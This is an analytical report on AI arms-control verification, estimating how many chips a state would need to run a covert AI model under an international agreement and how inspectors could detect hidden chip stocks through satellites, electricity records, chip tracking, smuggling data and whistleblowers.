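Most of these rates are based on prices, which can fall even when the number of chips needed to run a model stays the same. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the premium on reasoning models had reflected market power more than cost. An analyst who treated the 96% price difference as a technical gain would have badly overestimated how fast the hardware requirement was falling.

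Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in an earlier analysis, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while technical progress can continue. This one-time effect of competition may explain some of the largest estimates. Epoch AI once estimated that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

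Even open-weight prices are only an approximate guide to running costs. Providers charge very different amounts for the same model, partly because some offer faster responses. A provider's price also falls when it replaces its H100s with newer chips, although an H100 produces no more than before. For a state with a fixed, hidden stock of chips, the useful figure is output per chip, which few companies publish.

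Benchmarks also tend to flatter distilled models, so some of the measured fall may not carry over to real work.

### Why the rates can't be multiplied

Multiplying all these gains together would be misleading. Distillation cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of 17, sparsity by 18, quantisation by 3, batching by perhaps 15 and shorter reasoning by 8.6. The product is about 118,000, which would imply that 10,000 copies could run on less than a hundredth of one H100.

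This counts many savings twice. The reference model is already sparse, runs at 8 bits and uses large batches, so the 500-chip estimate includes most of those gains. The techniques also rely on the same spare capacity. Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during memory reads, but large batches use those units too.

The annual rates overlap in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation, sparse models and better training data, so their threefold rate can't be added to a separate allowance for better distillation. Some of that rate may be a one-off gain from developers adopting distillation during those years. A state that has already distilled its model could not repeat that gain.

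Multiplying a software rate by a hardware rate is reasonable if the software rate excludes hardware improvements. If a developer's software became 3 times as efficient each year and its chips 1.4 times as efficient, the same work would take about 4.2 times less power each year.

### What reaches a frozen stock of chips

Suppose verifiers track every new AI chip from the factory once an agreement begins, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends. A state may still have hidden chips from before the agreement, but it can no longer easily add to them.

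Most software gains still reach such a state. Quilici and colleagues' benchmark alone prompted more than 50 improvements to serving software, much of which is open-source, so anyone can download it. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduces another benchmark for running agents and reports that ways of serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved almost daily after the model's release.

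Gains from better-trained small models take more work, because the state has to train a new student or adapt a published one. A state with a hidden training cluster can do either quickly. By the earlier estimate, training a new student takes about four days on 3,400 H100s. That time will probably shrink, since *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

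The state mostly misses out on newer chips. If energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, after three years without them it would use 2.7 times as much power for the same work as a rival that replaces its hardware. The real gap could be wider, as the B300's twelvefold advantage over the H100 suggests. The state also falls behind faster if it stops getting new chips just before a jump in performance than if it stops just after one. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, replaced older chips.

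Tracking might also fail, in which case a hidden stock of chips could keep growing rather than stay frozen. Before any such agreement existed, Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

Older chips also gain less from new software, because engineers write most of it for the hardware customers are buying now. Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, ran Kimi K3 poorly, partly because neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers had focused on tuning software for them. A state could do that tuning itself, but it can't add memory to a chip. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when few sessions ran at once, but fell behind at high volume because it ran out of memory. The H100 has little more than half as much memory as the H200.

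### The reduced reference deployment

For a frozen stock of H100s, the low case assumes that software cuts the number of chips needed to run a given capability by a factor of 1.5 a year, the bottom of Tadepalli's range. The high case uses the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best open-weight models.

The table applies both rates to two starting points. In the rows for the teacher's ability, the state starts with the teacher and replaces it with more efficient models only once they match it. In the rows for the student's ability, the state distils at once, accepts the loss of ability, and then moves to more efficient models at that lower level. Each row holds the amount of work constant at what 10,000 or 1,000,000 copies could do at the start, though fewer copies may be enough later.

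| Work and rate | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 copies, teacher's ability, low | 500 H100s, 0.65 MW | 330 H100s, 0.43 MW | 220 H100s, 0.29 MW | 150 H100s, 0.19 MW |
| 10,000 copies, teacher's ability, high | 500 H100s, 0.65 MW | 170 H100s, 0.22 MW | 56 H100s, 0.07 MW | 19 H100s, 0.02 MW |
| 10,000 copies, student's ability, low | 30 H100s, 0.04 MW | 20 H100s, 0.03 MW | 14 H100s, 0.02 MW | 9 H100s, 0.01 MW |
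| 10,000 copies, student's ability, high | 30 H100s, 0.04 MW | 10 H100s, 0.01 MW | 4 H100s, under 0.01 MW | 2 H100s, under 0.01 MW |
| 1,000,000 copies, teacher's ability, low | 50,000 H100s, 65 MW | 33,000 H100s, 43 MW | 22,000 H100s, 29 MW | 15,000 H100s, 19 MW |
| 1,000,000 copies, teacher's ability, high | 50,000 H100s, 65 MW | 17,000 H100s, 22 MW | 5,600 H100s, 7.2 MW | 1,900 H100s, 2.4 MW |
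| 1,000,000 copies, student's ability, low | 3,000 H100s, 3.9 MW | 2,000 H100s, 2.6 MW | 1,300 H100s, 1.7 MW | 890 H100s, 1.2 MW |
| 1,000,000 copies, student's ability, high | 3,000 H100s, 3.9 MW | 1,000 H100s, 1.3 MW | 330 H100s, 0.43 MW | 110 H100s, 0.14 MW |

The low case requires little innovation. It amounts to a factor of 3.4 over three years, which the state could get without a smaller model by doubling the achieved fraction to 10% and cutting tokens per task by about 40%. Progress could still be slower. *Memory Scarcity* assumes efficiency improves by 30% a year, or by 15% if current techniques run out.

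The high case is a factor of 27. One way to reach it would be to triple the achieved fraction to 15% and cut the tokens per task and the active parameters to a third each. The student would then have to do with 1 billion active parameters everything it did with 3 billion. This is conceivable for narrow work but doubtful for general agents, if Denain is right that they have a minimum size.

At the top of Tadepalli's range, a factor of 7.5 a year, a million copies of the student would run on seven H100s after three years. Even with the same improvements in the achieved fraction and tokens per task, the model could have only about 64 million active parameters, around a tenth as many as the smallest student the Qwen team trained. This rate is therefore very unlikely to last three years in a model that has already been distilled.

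Long contexts could also stop the student's footprint from shrinking this far. In Quilici and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request contained 88,000 tokens. Even at 890 bytes per token, a million caches of that length would fill the memory of almost 1,000 H100s, more than the student needs after three years in either case. The state could keep the caches of waiting agents in ordinary memory, but this would slow the work.

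Distillation immediately gives the same saving as two and a half years of progress in the high case, or seven years in the low case. A state with 3,400 hidden H100s could run a million copies of the student from the start. If it needed the teacher's full ability, it would have to wait about two and a half years in the high case, or more than six and a half in the low case, before those chips could do the work of a million copies.

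By then the teacher's ability may be worth less. Gundlach and colleagues found that although a fixed level of performance became cheaper, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers kept building larger models that reasoned for longer. If the agreement keeps permitted models at a fixed level, the covert model keeps its lead while its footprint shrinks. If permitted models keep improving, the state has to train stronger models to stay ahead, and running those could take more chips each year.

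## How much inference strategic uses need

A state that kept the 3,400 chips it used to train the reference model could run about 68,000 copies of it, or 1.1 million copies of a student. It would need new capacity only for uses that required more copies. The volume premise depends on every worthwhile advantage requiring a lot of inference. That is plausible for running an economy but doubtful for finding one new enzyme, so each kind of use needs its own estimate.

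### Five kinds of use

A convenient unit is the agent-hour, an hour of continuous work by one copy. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writes 180,000 tokens in that time. One H100 runs 20 copies of the reference model, so a job of a fixed size needs

chips = agent-hours ÷ (20 × hours available)

with a minimum of 16 chips to hold the model at all. The time available matters a great deal. A job of a million agent-hours takes 2,100 chips if the state wants the result in a day, 300 if it can wait a week and 70 if it can wait a month. Continuous uses don't allow this trade, because new work arrives every day.

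| Use | Assumed work | H100s, teacher | H100s, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery or design | 1,000 to 100,000 agent-hours within a week | 16 to 30 | 1 to 2 |
| An intelligence or cyber campaign | 100 to 10,000 copies for three months (0.2 to 22 million agent-hours) | 16 to 500 | 1 to 30 |
| Continuous military support | 10,000 to 100,000 copies (90 to 900 million agent-hours a year) | 500 to 5,000 | 30 to 300 |
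| Automating AI research | 10,000 to 1,000,000 copies (90 million to 9 billion agent-hours a year) | 500 to 50,000 | 30 to 3,000 |
| Raising output across an economy | 10 to 100 million copies (90 to 900 billion agent-hours a year) | 500,000 to 5,000,000 | 30,000 to 300,000 |

Only the estimate for a discovery is based on a measured case. The other figures are rough assumptions about how many copies a state would want, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten. The figures in the student column hold only if a student model can do the work, which is least likely for discoveries.

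An allowance of 10,000 copies is generous for a campaign. A copy running nonstop works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees, so 10,000 copies work as many hours as about 42,000 people. Bulk intelligence work could need more because it is mostly reading. An H100 running the reference model processes about 3,300 input tokens a second, or 285 million a day. Ten million intercepted messages a day, at 500 tokens each, would occupy 18 chips. A billion a day would occupy about 1,750, unless a student model first filtered out the uninteresting ones.

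Military support is harder to bound. The high figure corresponds to 100,000 officers, analysts and planners who each keep one copy busy all the time. Most would use it less in peacetime, but in a crisis they would all want answers at once, so the armed forces would have to hold enough chips for the peak. Dispersal would also increase the number of chips needed. If 200 ships and bases each needed their own installation of the teacher, they would need at least 3,200 H100s, because each installation requires at least 16 however little it is used. A student would need only one chip per site.

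Automating AI research has the widest range because nobody knows how much extra copies would help. Ideas for new training methods have to be tested, and the tests need chips too. If a state with 3,400 chips used 500 of them to run 10,000 researcher copies, it would have 2,900 left for all the experiments those copies proposed. Beyond some point, more copies would only add to the experiments waiting for chips. If the research succeeded, the state would probably want to use the results to train a larger model, which would again expose it to verifiers' measures against covert training.

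Economy-wide use is the only case that still seems likely to need a lot of inference hardware. Even with distilled models, running 10 million copies would take 30,000 H100s and about 39 MW. The chips may not be the main obstacle to secrecy, since millions of employees would be working with the model.

### A discovery on a few chips

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that the company's Claude model found a previously undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A row of evenly spaced repeats lies next to the enzyme's gene, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

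*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that scientists started by giving the model, Claude Mythos 5, a single brief. It was to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists. The CRISPR-like system turned up in a side investigation, when an agent reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noticed repeated sequences.

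The campaign took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. That is about 2,800 tokens a second, which three H100s could generate if the model were the size of the reference model. The total comes to 1,200 agent-hours, or 60 H100-hours, which would cost about $120 at $2 per H100-hour. The 16 chips that the model needs anyway could generate all the tokens in under four hours.

Counting sessions instead of tokens gives a higher figure of 48 chips, which assumes that all 949 agents wrote continuously for the full 21.5 hours. But the average session contained only 227,000 tokens, about 76 minutes of continuous writing, so the agents must have spent much of the time waiting or finished early. Both estimates could be too low if Mythos 5 is much bigger than the reference model, and the token total may leave out text that agents read again from the cache. With ten times the active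 parameters, the campaign would take about 30 chips by tokens and 480 by sessions, and the model itself would need at least 128. The training cluster has many times more chips than any of these figures.

How much this computing contributed to the discovery is disputed. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a specialist at the University of Copenhagen. According to Rodríguez Mestre, Anthropic's finding matched work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided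 the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the agents started closer to the answer than a state's agents would with only a database and a brief.

Anthropic also chose which result to publish, and counting unsuccessful search campaigns would raise the compute needed per discovery. If only one campaign in a hundred found anything, a discovery would take 6,000 H100-hours, or less than two hours on 3,400 chips.

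A more serious reservation is that nobody knows what the enzyme system does. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not yet shown that the enzyme is active. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, notes that the system's usefulness, if any, remains unclear. The case is good evidence that a few chips are enough to find something new in biology, but much weaker evidence that they are enough to give a state an advantage.

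### When the laboratory limits the pace

Protein design comes closer to a useful product. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that bind to a target protein. Many medicines work this way. The models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of their 1,320 designs bound in independent laboratory tests. People only approved access requests, kept the machines running and ordered the tests.

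Much of the computing went into specialist models that design proteins and predict their shapes. When Claude worked on all its targets at once, it could use up to 12,500 H100-hours on these models over 48 hours, or about 260 chips. That is over 200 times the chip-hours estimated for the enzyme search. In a second arrangement, it could use up to 2,500 H100-hours per target over 24 hours, or about 100 chips per target. A calculation based only on the tokens an agent writes would miss all of this. Within weeks, the models needed less computing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude made more than 30 such models about four times faster on average. If the models in the first campaign sped up that much, a target would take about 26 chips for a day.

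Physical tests cost more than the computing in at least one later project. EconoTimes' *Citrini Says Lab Costs Nearly Triple Computing in Claude Protein Test* (2026) covers a search for proteins that bind scorpion toxins, in which Claude generated 318,484 designs in 64 hours. The laboratories tested 211, about one in 1,500, and 17 met the standard for binding. Citrini Research, which funded the work, said the tests cost almost three times as much as the computing. A state with ten times the chips could have generated about 3 million designs, but without more laboratory capacity it would still have tested 211. More inference might improve the choice of designs to test, but that benefit is much smaller than the volume premise implies.

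### Research calculations for under $3 each

Theoretical physics needs no laboratory, so inference could matter more there. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. The answers are easy to check and hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs.

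The complete run cost $116.28, or $2.33 a problem. Astra generated 920,000 tokens and processed 2.9 million new input tokens, plus 33.6 million from the cache. The reference model would need about half an H100-hour to generate that output and process the new input. Astra is probably more expensive to run, but at $2 per chip-hour, $116.28 would buy only 58 H100-hours. Even if the run used that much compute, 3,400 chips could work through about 70,000 such problems a day.

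No state has 70,000 good questions to ask each day. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. When they wrote in October 2026, agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They found that agents chose problems poorly and were bad at switching to an easier, equally interesting question when the original was too hard, so experts still had to set the direction. This is their own experience, and other researchers may not share it. If it applies to a covert model, the supply of skilled people who know what to ask would limit the advantage before the supply of chips does. They also expect more advanced problems to need more resources.

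In the same test, generating more text was a poor substitute for ability. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote 25 times as much text as Astra and solved 27 problems, while Astra solved every problem that any other model solved. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so DeepSeek's model might have solved a few more with repeated attempts. Still, the comparison suggests that a rival running very many copies of weaker models could fail at tasks that a few copies of a stronger model do easily.

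### If better answers take more computing

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that longer reasoning requires extra compute on every task, which is a reason to expect larger footprints. He calculates that if a model reaches a given level by using 100 times as much inference per task, its owner can apply it to only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. The 3,400 chips would then do the work of 680 copies instead of 68,000, and 10,000 copies would need 50,000 chips and 65 MW. The hidden cluster would be too small for a military staff or research programme that it could otherwise have run.

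The same argument makes narrow use more dangerous. An owner can't train a model to be better at only one hard problem, but it can use a thousand times more inference on that problem than on the rest. Ord suggests that someone might scale up inference by a factor of 100,000 for a few important tasks and match a new tier of model. If an ordinary attempt at a research problem takes 1.2 H100-hours, the upper estimate for Astra, an attempt with 100,000 times as much computing would occupy 3,400 H100s for about a day and a half. At that rate, a state could answer twenty such questions in a month.

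Performance often stops improving after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and raising that plateau takes substantial research. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where people would need to think for a long time. Judgements about an adversary's intentions don't fit either description well.

The usual reply to the argument about copies is that each unit of inference gets cheaper. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they drew on. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in inference per task would be offset in about two years. A state with a fixed stock of chips could more realistically expect at most a threefold gain in efficiency each year, and offsetting the same increase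 at that rate would take a little over four years. Until then, the state would have fewer useful copies, and its lead might shrink.

A developer can also shift computation from use into training. Ord describes a cycle in which the developer boosts a model with extra inference, distils the result into a new model, and repeats. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. The finished program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, and 3,055 when it moved without searching. It still played at a professional level without search, so training had turned much of the slow search into quick judgement, but far from all of it. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory use the full cycle successfully for language models, and thought it might stall early.

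TheoPhysEval also gives some reason to doubt that better answers have to be longer. Of the five agents, Astra solved the most problems and wrote the least, while the others wrote between 6 and 25 times as much. Astra may use more computation for each token, though, so it didn't necessarily use less in total.

### Advantage over rivals

So far V has been the amount of use that gets a job done. But advantage is relative, and other states have computers too.

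Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every actor get more from a fixed budget. The actors with the largest budgets can therefore keep their lead, reaching better performance while others catch up with their earlier results.

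Their model concerns training, but the reasoning also applies to inference. If distillation lets a state with 3,400 hidden chips run 17 times as many copies, it lets a rival with 340,000 legal chips do the same, so the rival can still run a hundred times as many copies as the state. Pilz and colleagues add that large actors might use that surplus for defence, by running more or faster copies to detect and counter attacks from less capable models.

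Two of their exceptions matter here. When performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, extra computing stops helping and smaller actors catch up. In zero-sum competition, where all the value comes from beating an opponent, a slight lead can bring a large reward. They give financial trading and litigation as examples, and much military competition is similar. Some capabilities may also favour the attacker so strongly that a bigger fleet can't defend against them. For example, even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker one designed.

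An arms agreement changes this by limiting what compliant states may train. They keep their large fleets of chips but have to run permitted models on them, while the violator has a better model and few chips. The rivals' extra chips should give them the advantage on tasks that both models can do, but the physics results suggest that those chips help little on tasks that only the covert model can do. The covert model's advantage then lies almost entirely in those tasks, and how much inference it needs depends on how many of them are worth doing.

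*Meek Models* challenges the idea that the biggest budgets keep winning. It uses a common formula for how a model's error in predicting text falls with training computation:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the number of operations. Only the second term can shrink, and each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of it. At 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the reference model's training run, the loss is 1.84. A hundred times as many operations lowers it only to 1.77. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. With these numbers, the gap between their models widens until a little over three years after the fixed budget was state of the art, then narrows. With an older version of the formula, the peak comes at about ten years.

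People who only run models catch up sooner. When inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget can run a model that took a hundred times as much computation to train. On the examination benchmark MMLU-Pro, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens closed most of the gap with the best models.

For a covert model, this means that a small hidden budget is enough to run something close to the best model available. But if training a bigger model brings so little, the forbidden model may barely outperform the permitted ones, and the outcome again depends on the rivals' numbers. Both conclusions are uncertain, because falling loss on ordinary text may be a poor guide to the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure of their result for such models and for competitive settings. Even under their assumptions, the better-funded developer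 keeps its lead longer on tasks with many steps, which are common in strategic work.

The value of a hidden fleet therefore depends heavily on the type of agreement. A hidden fleet of 100,000 H100s could run 2 million copies of the reference model. This would bring little advantage under an agreement like the main plan in *AI 2040*, which regulates the use of giant clusters but leaves them running. If other states legally ran 10 million such chips, they would have 200 million copies of their own models.

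Under an agreement that dismantled the chip industry and most existing chips, the same 100,000 H100s might be the largest fleet in the world. Their owner could also keep improving its algorithms in secret while legal research stood still. If the algorithms became 10 to 100 times more efficient over a decade, the fleet could do what 1 to 10 million H100s could have done at the start. It might then be close to automating AI research completely. A strict limit on legal computing makes a covert fleet harder to build but more valuable to have, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

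### Why savings may go into more copies

If a new technique halves the number of chips each copy needs, the owner can switch off half its chips or run twice as many copies. Companies mostly do something like the second. After Anthropic made its protein tools four times faster, it co-sponsored a design competition that lab-tested over 5,000 designs, almost four times as many as in its own first campaign. Economists call this a rebound effect, and it could keep a covert model's footprint large no matter how efficient inference becomes.

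The size of the rebound depends on how much more the owner uses the model as it gets cheaper. In a simple version,

V is proportional to c^(−e), so the number of chips, V × c, is proportional to c^(1−e)

where e measures how strongly use responds to cost. Suppose c falls to a tenth. If e is 0.5, use rises about threefold and the number of chips falls to about a third. If e is 1, use rises tenfold and the number of chips stays the same. If e is 1.5, use rises 32-fold and the owner needs three times as many chips as before.

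A single discovery has a low e, because an enzyme only has to be found once and limited laboratory capacity reduces the value of extra designs. A cyber campaign's limited number of targets also keeps e down. The value of e is probably highest for AI research and economy-wide use, where there is nearly always more work for another copy to do. It also rises if rivals respond to cheaper inference with larger fleets or longer reasoning.

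A covert state differs from a company in that adding capacity raises its risk of exposure as well as its costs. Running extra copies of the model on chips it already has and hides costs little beyond electricity, so it would be expected to use all of those chips. Building another data centre, however, might reveal the whole programme. The state would therefore use efficiency gains to run more copies until its hidden chips were fully used, then expand only if the additional advantage justified the risk. Its footprint would stay constant as efficiency improved, at a level that verifiers had already failed to notice.

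## How small an installation verifiers can find

A state that uses its hidden chips to capacity before it builds anything gives verifiers no construction to look for. They could still find the chips, or notice when the state added more. Their chances depend on the two remaining quantities in the inequality, D (the smallest addition of capacity they would notice) and H (the hidden stock).

### Sites of 100 to 100,000 chips

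Koopmanschap and Barten rate methods of detection at four sizes of site, assuming that the owner makes no effort to hide it.

| Size of site | Power | Satellite images | Aerial images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Work | Work | Work partly |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Fail | Work partly | Work partly |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail |

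If the owner tries to hide the site, all three methods work only partly at 100,000 H100e and fail at the smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten call this part of their analysis very uncertain, but they still think a site of 100,000 H100e would be hard to hide.

Images are useful mainly because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment stands outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, even though its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100e usually uses the kind of air-cooled chiller also found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An installation of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning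 units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The 10 MW threshold comes from a single piece of open research, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four facilities are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort or by intelligence agencies. The result is therefore better evidence that verifiers can find a 10 MW site than that they can't find a 5 MW one.

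Electricity records have a different weakness. The number of candidate sites rises steeply as the load falls. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, since it misses many company-owned and Chinese facilities. If 50 teams of inspectors each visited one site a week, they could visit 1,325 sites in about six months. Visiting 10,000 to 30,000 would take them 4 to 12 years.

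Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre looks like any of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Verifiers can narrow the search by combining methods, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power. But they need the cooperation of utilities to read electricity records, and permission to fly over a site. If the suspect is a government, it can refuse both, and verifiers then have to rely on satellites.

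For a site that nobody is hiding, D is therefore about 10,000 H100e, enough to run 200,000 copies of the reference teacher or 3.3 million copies of the student. The smaller reference deployment, 10,000 copies of the teacher on 500 chips, falls between the bottom two rows of the table. Some proposed agreements would regulate even smaller sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed monitoring every cluster above 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s is the smallest installation that can run the reference model, and no image would reveal it.

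### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely mainly on tracking chips and search for secret data centres to supplement this. They expect secret data centres to be hard to find, and they point out that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so that several modest buildings can replace a large one. Chips are closer than buildings to the activity that an agreement regulates, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

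Verifiers would establish where the chips are on one date, using declarations, inspections and factory records, and then track them. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. A later system might check each chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but this would require chips with better protection against tampering.

A chip register can reveal that 500 chips are missing whether they sit in one building or ten, while a satellite is less sensitive to small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips can in principle work at any size, although a state could more easily divert a small number. They expect the search for chips that are already hidden to be the first part of verification to fail. If tracking works from the start of an agreement, verifiers have to make that search only once, because the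 hidden stock can't grow afterwards.

The register can't account for chips that disappeared before it existed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had identified the facilities that housed 15% of these chips, in a project that covered only large sites. It had also identified the owners of 15.7 million. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that verifiers could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

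This limit is probably far too high for any one state, since the untraced chips have many owners. It could also be too low, because knowing who bought a chip does not establish where it is now.

### Purchases, insiders and intelligence

Chip smuggling is a real test of how well investigators can trace purchases. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

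The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the alleged cases of diversion, which come to about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e), then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles. The median is 530,000 H100e for the first method and 700,000 H100e for the second.

The known cases range from a student with six chips to a scheme that allegedly diverted about 80,000. Investigators and journalists can evidently find small transactions as well as large ones, because any purchase involves sellers, payments and shipping documents. In one case, a $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff.

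Epoch AI's median assumption is that only a quarter of diverted chips have been discovered, within a range of 10% to 80%. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Investigators often learn of shipments only after the chips are gone, as when they catch a repeat offender and reconstruct earlier shipments. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, so some 50,000 were missing even though the buyer was known.

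Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and many buyers are ordinary companies that inspectors could visit under an agreement. But a government hiding chips would have more power over records and companies than a smuggler does. The smuggling figures therefore show that hundreds of thousands of chips can escape one country's controls, but not how many could escape inspectors from both sides.

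People are another source of evidence that depends less on the size of the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues doubt that they would reliably reveal small-scale use. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, but rate information gathering as partly effective at 100 H100e, where satellites, aircraft and electricity records all fail.

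A simple calculation shows why these views are compatible. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 people, the chance that at least one reveals it is 10% a year. With 100 people it is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. The 1% is invented, and frightened or loyal staff could be much more discreet. Whatever the true rate, the calculation should count everyone who knows about the covert model, including those who trained it. Distillation can cut the number of chips needed to run the model by a factor of 17, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who built the teacher model and could reveal the secret.

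Intelligence services might also intercept communications or break into computers. They would learn little from the volume of network traffic, because ten thousand copies writing 50 tokens a second produce about 2 megabytes of text a second, roughly as much data as one ultra-high-definition video stream. Seismic and acoustic instruments can pick up the fans and compressors of a data centre, even an underground one, but someone has to place them nearby. Inspectors can therefore use them to help confirm a suspicion, but not to search a whole country. Intelligence services keep secret what they can achieve by combining all these methods, so public estimates of D may be too high.

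### How large the hidden stock might be

A member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team has personally guessed that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips would escape the institute's proposed agreement. The guess assumes that governments fear superintelligence enough to accept very intrusive inspections. It allows for AI chips that a state hides beforehand and gaming cards that it pools, though the author thinks inspectors would be quite likely to detect the pooled cards.

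The AI Futures Project estimates that China could covertly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% confidence interval), with a median of 1.5 million H100e. This assumes that China begins a competent effort a year before the agreement in *AI 2040* and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. "Covertly" here means that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, though it might strongly suspect one. The median doesn't account for the chance that verifiers find the chips later.

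In the branch of the scenario where China attempts a covert project, that project has only about 500,000 H100e. This is 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. The median estimate is 1.5 million, or 0.75%. The scenario follows one possible outcome from a wide range. Its writers disagreed about covert projects while writing it, and they list the subject among those that most need further research.

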